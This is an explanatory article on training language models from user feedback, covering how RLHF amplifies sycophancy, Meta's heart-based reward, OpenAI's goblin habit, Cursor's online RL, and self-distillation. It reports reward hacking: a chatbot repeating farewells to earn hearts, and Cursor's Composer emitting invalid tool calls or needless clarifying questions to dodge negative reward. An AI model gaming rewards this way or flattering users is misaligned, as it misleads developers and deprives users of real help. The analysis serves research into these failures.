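OpenAI changed its review process afterwards. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence for them is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. It also admitted that it had missed how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

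### Why optimisation enlarges a small bias towards agreement

The arithmetic that turned a 60% preference for brevity into brief answers 98% of the time also applies when one of the two answers is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which this effect makes a model more sycophantic. Sycophancy here means only agreeing with a false belief that the user's prompt conveys.

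Let p be the probability that the model agrees with the user's mistake before reinforcement learning. Give every possible answer the weight e^(reward/β), where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. W_agree is the average weight of the agreeing answers, W_correct that of the answers that correct the user, and W_all that of all answers, each in the proportions in which the starting model writes them. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, then

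change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(W_agree − W_correct) / W_all

Everything else in the formula is positive, so the model becomes more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when W_agree exceeds W_correct.

In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that they think it can. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correction in 52% of votes. The agreeing answer's reward is then only 0.08 higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.23, so the trained model agrees 36% of the time. If annotators had chosen the agreeing answer in 60% of votes, the trained model would agree 94% of the time.

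The factor p(1 − p) is small for a model that already assigns high probability to the correct facts, so training changes it little. If the model starts out agreeing in one of every thousand answers, the 52% preference raises this only to about two in a thousand.

When the KL penalty is strong, average rewards are enough to predict the effect of training: agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When the penalty is weak, the highest-scoring answers matter most, and the effect can reverse. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 5%, the most charming ones, score 3. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.15, so a developer who compared only the averages would expect agreement to fall. At β = 1, it does fall, from 20% to 15%. At β = 0.5, it rises to 42%, because the weaker penalty lets training make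 the few charming answers much more likely.

The rewards come from votes, and the relevant votes here are between an agreeing answer and a correction. Let q be the share of people who choose the agreeing answer in such a pair. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for corrections equals the average of ln(q / (1 − q)) over all such pairs. Agreeing answers can therefore win most of the votes and still have the lower average reward. For example, if they take 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth because the advice there is plainly dangerous, they win 54% of votes overall but have a lower average reward than the corrections.

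People may vote for an answer that agrees with a falsehood because supportive answers are nicer to read, even for someone who doesn't share the belief. A rater who does share it will also tend to think that the agreeing answer is right. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. They did not test this, but the possibility is worrying for anyone training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since the person who rates an answer is nearly always the person who asked for it.

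To measure how often reward models favour agreeing with the user, researchers took questions from public benchmarks and added either a hesitant guess by the user or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Larger reward models did no better, as the figure was similar for three models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion weights.

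They then used best-of-n sampling to select the answers with the highest reward. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward tended to favour agreement, and less so where it tended to favour correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

The two sets of prompts moved in opposite directions, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30–40% figure is less reliable. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user, and the corrections from one instructed to put accuracy first, so part of the lean may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. Some prompts also didn't involve a factual question. In one of three that the researchers drew at random, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

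Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

penalty = max(0, β · ln(W_agree / W_correct))

In the example with 52% of votes, a penalty of 0.08 exactly cancels the lead and leaves the model agreeing 20% of the time, as it did at the start. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected policy is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what else the model learned. They also derive a version that takes less computation and uses one penalty for all prompts. Earlier researchers had found that subtracting an agreement score reduces sycophancy in best-of-n sampling, but Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction.

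In practice, the penalty requires a detector that can recognise agreement and someone who knows which of the users' beliefs are false. A policy trained with the penalty would also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Claims about muscle and fat can be checked against a reference answer, but much of what went wrong with GPT-4o involved questions that have none, such as whether a chatbot should endorse somebody's anger at a relative.

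### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained chatbots that differed only in how much reward they received for a single emoji.

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to any message, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because their meaning is clear. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was also associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, using a million messages, a tenth of which had hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates that Meta later observed.

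So the reward model could predict hearts very well for chatbots that had not been trained to maximize its score. Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were then trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, 0.3 on a safety reward, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No reward for hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
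|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the largest gain was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, and the 9.7% gain was only just statistically significant. The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so the drop shows that users and annotators wanted different things, but not which group had better judgement. Safety scores also fell. The hearts reward tended to give refusals low scores, even when refusing was appropriate, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

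When the researchers read samples, the most visible change was a bubblier tone with more exclamation marks. Answers had not become longer. The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The training unintentionally taught the policy to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The farewell did little to make the conversation pleasant, but the reward model could not separate a sign of a good conversation from a cause of one. The policy also asked about half as many follow-up questions, since a question keeps a conversation open. In one exchange with the most heavily trained version, a user typed gibberish several times and got a new farewell each time.

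Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the weight of 0.3, where the model would say goodbye turn after turn. But the habit was already growing at 0.1, where the share of messages with "bye" nearly tripled, accounting for about three-fifths of the total increase. The researchers suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they had not tried this. They also found that the hearts model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and they recommend using it only alongside separate checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety.

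### Verbal habits

Another team at Meta, which builds chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, trusted its users' reactions less. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the team's models. The team trained predictors of several reactions, including hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user replied within ten minutes. The data remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The team used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, to select example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Its main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators, whose quality it could control. The team still considers it an open question how to use such reactions in reinforcement learning.

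The team still ran into overoptimisation despite using annotators' comparisons. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In a week-long A/B test, the measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised it by 18.2%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. These figures measure how much people chatted, which was the team's stated objective, but none of them show whether the conversations did people any good.

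Nie and colleagues also check whether the answers annotators chose differ from those they rejected in length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases such as "I feel like...". If a phrase is much more common among the chosen answers, training may start to reward the phrase itself. The team also filters out comparisons by how much the two answers differ in length or number of emoji, but these precautions only work for habits that somebody has thought to measure.

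OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The company noticed the pattern after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

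The cause became clear a few months later. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI had trained this personality with its own reward for a playful, nerdy style. When the company compared answers to the same problems, the reward was higher for those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI's account doesn't trace this reward to users' ratings, so this is a case of rewarding a matter of taste more generally.

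During training, OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI had also reused its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so each generation could learn the habit from the last. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins.

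A single goblin can be charming, and a rater who sees one answer with a goblin in it may be right to prefer it. The problem is repetition across thousands of answers, which rating answers one at a time can't detect. The same is true of a cheerful goodbye or a compliment.

### Learning from what programmers keep

Cursor's Tab model predicts the next edit as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Too many wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

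0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes no suggestion below that point. Cursor's developers set the threshold through their choice of reward values, based on how much interruption they consider tolerable. The reward they actually use also depends on the size of the suggestion. Without some adjustment like this, a model could presumably raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only trivial edits.

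Cursor's update rule is valid only for suggestions from the current model, so the company has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers typed as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the gain came from showing them fewer unwanted ones.

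Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that developers can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer. They therefore train on real sessions, in a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, and convert the users' responses into rewards.
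2. Calculate how to adjust the weights, and adjust them.
3. Run the new version on Cursor's test suites to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. Release it to users, and begin again.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Training on older data is more likely to keep reinforcing a behaviour that no longer helps. The batches have to be large because the reward is noisy. Suppose 80% of Composer's edits survive in the user's code and a new version raises that to 81.8%. A developer would need about 7,300 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every edit were independent.

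In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Response time also fell by 10.3%. The post gives no starting rates or margins of error, and a faster assistant may irritate people less even if its code is no better. The results are best taken as modest evidence that the method works in a product where people notice bad output quickly.

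Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail and never received the negative reward. Cursor now counts invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward over code it had not written. This behaviour was harder to spot than a broken call because programmers sometimes need such a question. The reward function never discouraged questions, however many it received, and without intervention Composer's rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise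 the editing rate.

Tab's reward similarly doesn't penalize the model for showing nothing. Tab is meant to work this way, because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion and loses little when none appears. But a person who asks Composer to change a program and gets a needless question instead loses time.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users than in a simulation, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and object when it isn't done. Each attempted hack therefore serves as a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

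That last sentence is true, but it assumes that users' displeasure reaches the reward, and even in Cursor's own examples it did not. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call presumably noticed, but the software discarded those examples. Cursor's monitoring caught the unnecessary questions, and Cursor doesn't attribute either discovery to a user's complaint in its post. Real users supplied the evidence of a problem, but the company's engineers had to look for it outside the reward.

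The GPT-4o update is a harder case for the argument. The reward based on users' clicks and the A/B test on live traffic both counted in the update's favour. After the update had reached all users, OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That conclusion came from people interpreting feedback from the same users whose approval had helped to get the model launched.

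A programmer who accepts a bad edit will often discover the problem when the program fails, and then delete the edit. Counting the edits that persist therefore corrects for some of the user's mistaken first impressions. With personal advice, a user who is told that a reckless plan is brilliant gives a thumbs-up immediately. If the plan fails months later, they may not connect the failure with the chatbot, and they have no reason to change their rating. Cursor's argument is strongest where something like a test can check the user's opinion. Even there it has limits, because an edit can also persist when nobody has read it.

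Some users also do not object to what a developer regards as a fault. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). About 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026), and some of them protested. They found its successor, GPT-5.2, less in tune with them, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discouraged the relationships they had formed with the older model. They were not defending the April update, since they were using the version that OpenAI had restored after rolling it back. But some valued the kind of attachment that OpenAI had decided to discourage, and users will not report behavior as cheating when it is what they want from the model.

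Measuring satisfaction after a longer delay might help. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Meta's experience suggests this is difficult. Han and colleagues could predict hearts well, but warn that long-term signals, such as whether a user stays, are much harder to model because they aren't tied to any particular answer. If someone leaves after forty conversations, a developer can't readily tell which reply drove them away. Staying is also an imperfect sign of satisfaction, since people may return to a companion that flatters them. Cursor is more hopeful about its own product because it expects agents to work on longer tasks, with users judging the finished result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer.

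Developers can also use complaints to find faults without turning each one into a reward. In May 2026, OpenAI tested a new default model for ChatGPT on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in them than its predecessor, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Developers can check the facts in a flagged reply to see whether the user was right. Two months earlier, OpenAI had revised the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant in response to users' feedback, saying that benchmarks do not always reveal such problems. Developers can't check a complaint about a cold or preachy reply against facts in the same way.

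## Do users' replies in ordinary conversation contain a usable signal?

A user who dislikes an answer can write back "shorter, please" or "that's not what I asked", or rephrase the question. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn much from such replies. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) argued that it can in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on such feedback helped on one benchmark and hurt on a harder one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it is biased.

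### Finding feedback in a chat log

Most of this research uses two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and mostly used them for everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the chatbot arena, where people are often testing the models rather than doing a task of their own.

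In their 2024 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted feedback into five categories. One member of the team read 300 LMSYS conversations, dropped those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations.

| Category | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
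| Correction | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "You're wrong." | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

Praise is rare, probably because a correction may get the user a better answer and thanks won't.

Researchers use language models to label more conversations than people can read. They give the model each conversation with definitions of the categories and ask it to copy out any feedback. This works only moderately well. The 2024 extractor flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, and 58 were correct. Some of its errors are debatable. After a chatbot described how it worked, one user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", which could be a new question or a hint that the description left something out.

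Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely, even within WildChat. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, count criticism in 14% of follow-up messages and praise in 1%. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, find 17% and 1%. In Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, users try again with some kind of feedback in about 36% of follow-ups. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations by hand and marked feedback in 30 of the users' first replies. The samples differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from how each team distinguishes reacting to an answer from continuing the task.

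The teams also don't always agree on whether a reply is positive or negative. Under the 2024 categories, a request for clarification is a mild complaint, whereas Peng and colleagues label a relevant follow-up question as positive because it shows engagement. "Can you say more about step two?" could therefore count against an answer in one dataset and for it in another. And many users don't state their opinion at all. Naous and colleagues point out that someone may notice that an answer is incomplete and just refine the request.

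### From complaints to training data

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, turned WildChat into a set of preference pairs:

1. GPT-4 reads all 148,715 conversations with more than one turn and looks for messages that meet any of nine criteria for satisfaction, such as gratitude, or nine for dissatisfaction, such as a factual error or insufficient detail. About 12.8% of the conversations contain at least one.
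2. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example concise and direct answers.
3. The answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one. GPT-4 writes the preferred one, with the summary in its instructions and a reminder that the response should be safe.

This produced 20,281 pairs. In another version of the dataset, the model to be trained writes both answers, one without the summary and one with it.

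Training on the pairs helped, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from users' feedback. Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, went from winning 15.4% of comparisons to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests. But it reached 30.5% after training on GPT-4's answers to prompts from another dataset, with no user complaints involved. Feedback seems to have mattered more for Qwen 2 when it trained on its own answers. It rose from 24.9% to 36.1%, compared with 29.2% using the other dataset, though the different prompts could explain some of that gap.

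The first training results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues have a similar weakness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on answers that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model in 78% of comparisons, but training on randomly chosen chats gave 75%. A base model has not yet learned to hold a conversation, so training on almost any conversation will improve it.

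Peng and colleagues have better evidence from a reward model they trained on 186,000 labelled user replies rather than the usual comparisons between two answers. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the right answer despite distractions such as style and length. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%, though most of the eight did better than the new model on another benchmark, RewardBench. With the amount of data held fixed, using replies from ten times as many users produced a better reward model, which suggests that pooling users cancels out some individual quirks.

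### Why the gains did not carry over

Liu and colleagues began by improving the detector. They labelled 109 conversations in full and gave GPT-4o-mini a new prompt with worked examples. The model still found only 36% of the feedback in those conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Some of the noise in their training data therefore came from the detector, not from users.

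The researchers also read the prompts that had led users to praise the model. These were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts, and the researchers found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused, so they concentrated on complaints.

For each request that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer in two ways. "From scratch", it saw only the request. "With feedback", it also saw the old answer and the complaint. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new answer to the original request. For comparison, they trained the same models on from-scratch answers to random requests. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the purpose, and on 500 questions from WildBench, whose requests come from real users and are about five times as long. These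 are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Complained-about requests, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complained-about requests, with feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

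Using the content of the complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores but the worst WildBench scores of any training data, and Vicuna's WildBench score fell below its starting point. In a repeat with LMSYS data, feedback again lowered both WildBench scores, and it raised the MT-Bench score only for Vicuna.

They offer two possible explanations. Targeted corrections may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Alternatively, because WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

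The guessing explanation fits how the data was built. Suppose someone asks how sorting works and then complains that there was no Python example. The new answer includes one, and the model learns to give that answer to the original question, which didn't mention Python. Adding the example may be a good guess when the question is vague, but it is a bad one when the user has written 500 words of instructions and didn't ask for code.

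Before training anything, Liu and colleagues also compared the new answers using a reward model. On WildChat, the reward model scored the answer written with feedback higher than the one written from scratch in 9% of cases when given only the original request, and in 44% when given the user's complaint as well. On LMSYS, the figures were 19% and 48%. The from-scratch answers still came out slightly ahead when the complaint was included, but most of their lead disappeared.

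### Fixing the fault and losing the comparison

In the 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure separately whether a revised answer fixes what the user complained about and whether a judge prefers it, which a single score would combine. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise the original answers with and without seeing the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each complaint and decided whether each revision had dealt with it. In a separate comparison, the same model saw the conversation and both revisions, but not the complaint, and chose the better revision.

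| Result on real conversations | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issues fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Issues fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge prefers the revision made with feedback, all cases | 32.5% | 35% |
| Judge prefers it, where only that revision fixed the issue | 34% | 54% |

The last row covers 215 cases for the large model and 274 for the small one. In 63% of the large model's cases, the judge preferred the revision that hadn't fixed the issue. It called the rest of its misses ties.

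They also built a cleaner test from good answers to 500 hard prompts. A model planted an error in each answer and wrote a casual complaint like one a user might send. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. Even telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised the share by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the judge preferred it 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one.

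A judge that can't see the complaint has to detect the fault itself. If a model revising that database command overlooks a missing condition, a judge with similar knowledge may overlook it too. The judge has the advantage of seeing both versions, and the difference might alert it to the fault. But if it can't tell why the difference matters, it will choose on other grounds.

To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model, only one of which had fixed the planted error. It chose correctly in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without help, and in 72% of cases where it had needed the complaint. Qwen3-8B was right about its own revisions 68% of the time, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about the same revisions 81% of the time. Judges do tend to be worse at recognizing fixes they couldn't have made themselves, but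 72% is well above chance, so this can explain only part of the poor results on real conversations.

Another part of the explanation seems to be that the judge favors polish. Revisions changed style more often when made without feedback and content more often when made with it. In a follow-up test, the large model revised its unsuccessful revisions once more, with or without the complaint. The judge preferred the version produced without the complaint at any stage by 57% to 29%. In the 123 cases where only the version made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose that version just 34% of the time.

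### How much of this is about opinion?

Before the experiment, the researchers filtered out much of the subjective feedback. They asked a model whether each complaint would improve the answer for other people with the same question, and kept the 47.9% that passed. The prompt instructed the model to treat complaints about factual errors, logical flaws, safety issues and missing crucial information as relevant, and gave "I don't like your tone" and "Make it shorter" as examples of irrelevant feedback. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

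The filter is meant for cases like the paper's own example, in which a user asks for a pasta recipe and says only later that it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, and a model shouldn't learn to give everyone a vegan one. Because of the filter, the rise from 70% to 89% mostly concerns faults that would matter to anyone. It is good evidence that users point out real mistakes, but very little evidence about requests for a warmer or briefer answer.

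Jin and colleagues have another way to handle preferences that differ between users, such as a vegan's. They have a model summarise each user's preferences from past conversations and include the summary in the prompt during training, so that the model being trained learns what to write for that kind of reader. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to prefer full answers and 36% concise ones, so filtering out every comment about length would discard something that most of these users care about.

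The way Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured success on real conversations also has a problem. They counted an issue as fixed if a model judged that the revision did what the complaint asked. This favors a reviser that was given the complaint, and rewards it for following the complaint even if the user was mistaken. The problem matters less with planted errors, because the researchers know the right answer. Human annotators agreed well with the measure on planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81, but kappa was only 0.24 on 63 real examples.

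This makes the 34% hard to interpret. For the large model, the judge preferred the revision made with feedback in 32.5% of all real cases and in 34% of those where, according to the measure, only that revision fixed the issue. The recorded fix therefore made almost no difference to the judge's choice. This could be because the judge overlooked real fixes or because the measure often recorded fixes that weren't real. On the planted errors, where the measure is reliable, the corresponding figures were 27% and 55%. So those fixes often influenced the judge, but it still failed to prefer the fixed answer in nearly half of the cases. The judge does overlook some real fixes, then, but nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary conversation. Human comparisons could have settled this, but the annotators found the answers too long and too varied to compare reliably.

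The reply also does not fully explain the losses on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model on them, although they expect their findings to hold for training too. WildBench uses new questions, so its judge had no earlier complaint to overlook. A preference for polish might account for some of the drop, but Mistral's fall from 51.7 to 31.8 is large. A comment can clearly help a model repair the answer it refers to, but that does not show that training on the repaired answer helps the next user. Self-distillation on WildChat is one attempt to test whether it does.

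### What an LLM judge can hide

Other experiments suggest that a judge needs to know what the user wanted. When GPT-4 compared the pairs in WildFeedback, it often chose the answer written without the user's preferences. Once Shi and colleagues gave it those preferences as a checklist, it chose the intended answer more than 70% of the time in pairs where GPT-4 had written that answer. Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer how satisfied users were from what they wrote next, then had it play the user and rate the answers without seeing the real reply. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.49. The prompts were not identical, but the replies evidently contained information that the model couldn't guess.

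Showing the judge the user's comment creates another problem, because the judge then rewards revisions for obeying it. Suppose a user wrongly insists that muscle turns into fat and complains about being corrected. A revision that agrees with the user fully resolves the complaint, so the judge may record sycophancy as an improvement. Hiding the complaint might help the judge catch the false statement, but it would also make the judge more likely to undervalue a change that the user was right to want.

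A good overall score can also hide damage in one area. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of their data, in which such a complaint had counted against the answer. Without the corrections, a 4-billion-parameter reward model was slightly more accurate on ordinary chat (80.0% versus 79.3%) but far less accurate on requests that a model should refuse (28.5% versus 90.4%). A developer who checked only the chat score would have judged the uncorrected labels slightly better.

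The damage was detectable because the benchmark has a separate section for refusals, with known right answers. There is no such answer key for tone, so if a model learns from its users to be too flattering and the judge also scores flattery highly, the model's score will go up.

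## How does self-distillation turn a comment into a training signal?

Self-distillation trains a model to answer as if it had received a comment such as "warmer, please", even when it hasn't. The idea dates from the early 2020s, when researchers used it to build a fixed set of instructions or examples into a model's weights. In January 2026, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues applied it to feedback on individual answers with an algorithm called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

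### One comment, step by step

In the paper's illustration, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's function returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`. Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the list includes n. The user replies "Don't include n." To comply, the model would have to write `range(1, n)`, without the "+ 1".

1. The student, which is the model with only the question in its prompt, writes an answer.
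2. Feedback on that answer arrives as text.
3. The software builds a second prompt from the question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the original question correctly. It then appends the student's answer, as if the model were writing it now. With this prompt, the model is the self-teacher. It writes nothing new, but it assigns probabilities to the next token at every position in the old answer.
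4. The software compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the weights to move the student's towards the self-teacher's.

The third step takes little time, because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to write a new one token by token.

For most of this answer, the two roles give nearly the same probabilities. They differ after `range(1, n`, where the student continues with a plus sign. Hübotter and colleagues show the differences as colours, so the probabilities here are invented:

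| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| ) | 0.10 | 0.70 | +1.95 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last column is the token-level advantage:

A(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_before) / π(v | x, y_before) ]

Here π is the model, v a possible next token, x the question, f the feedback and y_before the answer up to that point. As in GRPO, a positive advantage makes a token more likely and a negative one less likely. The closing bracket gets a large positive advantage even though the student never wrote it. To save memory, the software calculates advantages only for the student's 20 or 100 most likely tokens at each position and treats the rest as one group.

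GRPO would make every token of the failed answer less likely, even though only the "+ 1" was wrong, and it would not identify the closing bracket as the better choice. If every answer in the group failed, the model would learn nothing with GRPO but could still learn from the comment with SDPO.

### Why matching the self-teacher is reinforcement learning

SDPO's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a sum over the positions t in the answer:

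L = Σ_t KL( student at t ‖ self-teacher at t, held fixed )

Holding the self-teacher fixed means treating its probabilities as constants when computing the update. The student and self-teacher share the same weights, so training could otherwise reduce the divergence between them by teaching the model to ignore feedback.

At the position in the table, the divergence is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.91. This is the student's average advantage with the sign reversed, so reducing the loss raises the average advantage, which is what reinforcement learning does. There is one complication. Reinforcement learning treats each advantage as a fixed number, but here the student's probability appears inside the advantage, so both change as the weights change. Writing ∇ for the gradient and π(v) for the student's probability of token v, the gradient of the divergence has two parts:

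∇KL = −Σ A(v) ∇π(v) − Σ π(v) ∇A(v)

With the self-teacher fixed, ∇A(v) = −∇log π(v). The second part therefore equals Σ π(v) ∇log π(v), which is the same as Σ ∇π(v), the gradient of the sum of all the student's probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The first part is the ordinary update of reinforcement learning, averaged over the tokens the student might have written:

∇KL = −E[ A(v) ∇log π(v) ]

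In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from "+" to ")" lowers the divergence by about 0.033, which matches the decrease calculated from the two advantages, 0.01 × (1.95 + 1.39). A developer who already has software for GRPO can therefore switch to SDPO mainly by replacing the advantages.

The equivalence holds at each position, taking the text before it as given. An early token also affects what the student writes later, and accounting for that adds another term to the gradient. Hübotter and colleagues included that term and found no measurable benefit.

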